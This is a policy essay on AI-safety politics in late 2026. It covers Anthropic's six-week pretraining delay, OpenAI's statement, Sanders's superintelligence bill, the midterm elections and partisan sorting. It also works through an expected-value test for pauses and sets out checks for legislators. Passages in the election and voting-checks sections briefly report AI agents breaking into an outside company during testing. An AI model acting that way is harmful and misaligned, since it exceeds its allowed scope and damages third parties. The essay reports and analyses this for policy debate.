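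An opinion piece in the newsletter Dossier soon accused Amodei and his allies of building a cartel, with safety rules that small competitors couldn't afford and a global regulator that would have to bargain with China. It reported that Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to a possible "Trojan horse", and that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, attacked the movement's ideology. Vance's suspicion is reasonable when companies ask for rules they helped to write, but it isn't evidence for or against the danger, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

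Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 and 24 September, and the White House signed its voluntary accord with technology companies on the 29th. In October, AI systems found serious security holes in the basic software of the internet. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, writes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that some people called the disclosures "Black October". He expects such emergencies to overlap and much AI policy to be made during them.

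On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned extinction in his victory speech. But NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes a campaign about the cost of living and corruption, so the election result is weak evidence that voters want a ban on superintelligence.

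The two funding networks' election records don't settle the question either. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First, which wants stricter rules, won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, backed 48 and at least 41 won, but many of those 48 were running in safe seats.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 November

Anthropic did not halt development, but Amodei wrote in the second part of his essay that it had moved its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing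 the delay.

News outlets described the delay in incompatible ways. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a release in its headline, while Common Dreams (2026) said the company was halting development of its most advanced models. The confusion about releases is understandable, because UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recently held back public releases as well. "Halting development" is harder to excuse, because in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A legislator who relied on the Common Dreams version could cite Anthropic as proof that a company can stop, when its chief executive had argued the opposite.

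Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check even the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when it is ready. The post also says that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. The blogger believes that some delay happened, because a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Funds that track a share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with safety.

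Amodei also set out what he wanted from Congress. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists five principles:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside the companies
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- slower development at the frontier

He wanted a federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him adding that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. That counts somewhat against the cartel theory, since a company trying to use regulation to protect itself would probably want the law to block both stricter state rules and lawsuits.

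Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the essay didn't go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international deal. He proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating.

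OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day under the names of Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. The statement calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman had dropped plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

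On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and promised to reintroduce his bill in January. He compared AI companies with toy makers, who would face an uproar if their products killed children. He acknowledged that his critics might be right but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reported the speech and, unlike Common Dreams, correctly described Anthropic's decision as a training delay.

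### Haste or inaction?

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by the time Sanders spoke. It had not banned superintelligence, required kill switches or audits, or made AI companies report incidents, so no federal law could be described as driven by alarm.

Coxon's warning mainly drew attention to existing ideas, so the proposals were less hasty than they seemed. Sanders and Casar had published an outline of their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. Six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits in July, when Senators Thune and Klobuchar were also working on a bill. California enacted rules for AI auditors the day after Coxon's post, but its legislature's session had ended on 31 August, so the alarm cannot have shaped the text. In Congress, the warning led mostly to calls for procedural steps, such as a special session and a select committee.

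The White House accord fits the definition of alarm-driven policy better, and it shows that alarm can lead to empty gestures as well as harsh laws. Three weeks after the post, the president and six companies responded to public fear by signing a document that required little of them and that no court can enforce.

Inaction was the greater failure that autumn, at least for modest policies. Whether Congress should have banned superintelligence depends on how large the risk is and whether a ban would work. The case for compulsory incident reporting depends much less on either question. AI agents had broken into a real company in July, and almost five months later federal law still didn't require developers to report such attacks.

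Moran was right to ask for prudence, because three months is a short time to write a good law. But prudence would have meant using that time to take evidence. When Solender wrote, the House had four days of business left before a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend part of them on a narrow bill about data centres.

Fear of crossing the president helped to keep officials quiet. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives sometimes phoned Trump to complain about a possible policy, which was then changed or dropped. Other former officials said that some people in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but wouldn't cross him. Kuran and Sunstein expect silence to spread this way. Each official who says nothing adds to the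 impression that nobody inside the government is worried.

The danger of haste may be greater in 2027. Some members of the new majority promised to act on AI, and an emergency in its first weeks could push a half-finished bill forward. Under Downs's cycle, public interest would be expected to fade by then, but new incidents could keep restarting it.

### Partisan sorting

Partisan sorting, in which people adopt a view because their party holds it, is a separate danger from panic and can last much longer. It happened with climate change. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright (2008) found in Gallup's polls that in the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only around four in ten Republicans did. The science had become stronger in the meantime, so better evidence alone does not prevent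 sorting.

AI has started to become a partisan issue in the same way. Democratic candidates campaigned against the technology industry in 2026, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the results as a warning to politicians who side with it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Casar called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would print. On the other side, Dossier links the safety movement to a major donor to Kamala Harris, and a commenter there groups warnings about AI with the "climate change hoax".

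The parties have not fully divided over AI, however. Republicans such as Anna Paulina Luna and Ted Cruz have called for action, and Public First supported the Republican Celeste Maloy, who has proposed a bill on AI and nuclear risks. Leading the Future, which has backed both Republicans and Democrats, spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Both parties also include voters who dislike data centres.

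Campaigners need to keep the issue bipartisan, because Trump can veto whatever Democrats pass. He told an interviewer before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", then added that the two sides would probably make deals. A Republican senator can more easily support an audit bill if voters at home don't see it as a Democratic attack on business. Sanders's language about billionaires may rally his own side but make that senator's vote harder to win. Campaigners who want support from both sides need a different messenger for each, and could reasonably ask a Republican to introduce the bill.

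### What a pause is worth

"Better safe than sorry" assumes that the proposed action makes people safer. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a pause, *r* the share of that risk the pause removes, *L* the cost of the catastrophe and *C* the cost of the pause. The pause is worth its cost if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as the pause. The condition then becomes p × r > 1%.

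| Share of the risk the pause removes | The pause pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| All of it | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| A tenth | 10% |
| A hundredth | Never |

Cheney's 1% happens to be the right threshold in the first row, where the pause removes all of the risk. A legislator who thinks the risk is 5% should support that pause but oppose one that removes only a tenth of the risk, even though her estimate is the same in both cases.

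People who fear extinction will say that 100 is far too low. If the catastrophe is 10,000 times as costly as the pause, even one that removes a tenth of the risk pays above 0.1%. But raising the stakes doesn't help if the pause might backfire. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it cuts the risk by a tenth, and a 20% chance that it raises the risk by half because development moves to a more careless company. The average effect is:

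0.8 × 10% − 0.2 × 50% = −2%

This pause makes catastrophe slightly more likely, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the case against the pause. High stakes are therefore a reason for legislators to ask about the details of a policy, even when they are told the stakes are too high to worry about them. The same calculation can count against waiting if dangerous systems may arrive before the next chance to act.

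### Checks before a vote

A legislator can start by asking whether she would have supported the bill before the frightening news. If not, someone should be able to tell her what the news revealed about the risk or the remedy. The Hugging Face attack meets this standard for incident reporting, because it showed that AI agents could attack an outside company during testing. Coxon's post meets it less well, since it mostly showed how worried some insiders were.

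The sponsor should then explain how the rule would interrupt the path to harm. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' capabilities. The mechanism is clear, because the delay prevents the model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. The national ban on data centres that Sanders supports would work by creating a shortage of computing power, but only if companies can't build elsewhere. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), a sceptical account from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Google has just announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia.

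Evidence that the remedy works will usually be thin, because nobody has regulated superintelligence before, so legislators can ask for a trial. Amodei calls his 14-day wait an experiment and recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, 14 days would be about an eighth of that time, and 60 to 90 days would be half to three-quarters. Outside evaluators could measure how much either wait slowed progress. They would also have to monitor the exemption for safety research, because a company might relabel other work to qualify.

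Review dates let legislators reconsider a law when they are calmer, but don't guarantee a different decision. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, with 16 surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A review is more useful if the law specifies beforehand what evidence would justify renewal and requires someone other than the agency using the powers to collect it.

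Laws also need a way to change their thresholds. In 2005, with the search for large asteroids well under way, Congress lowered the minimum size for the search from a kilometre to 140 metres, because asteroids smaller than a kilometre could still destroy a city. An AI law could begin with the few largest developers and extend to others as training becomes cheaper. But officials under pressure from industry could use that flexibility to exempt every developer, so they should have to publish their reasons for each change, including the test results they relied on.
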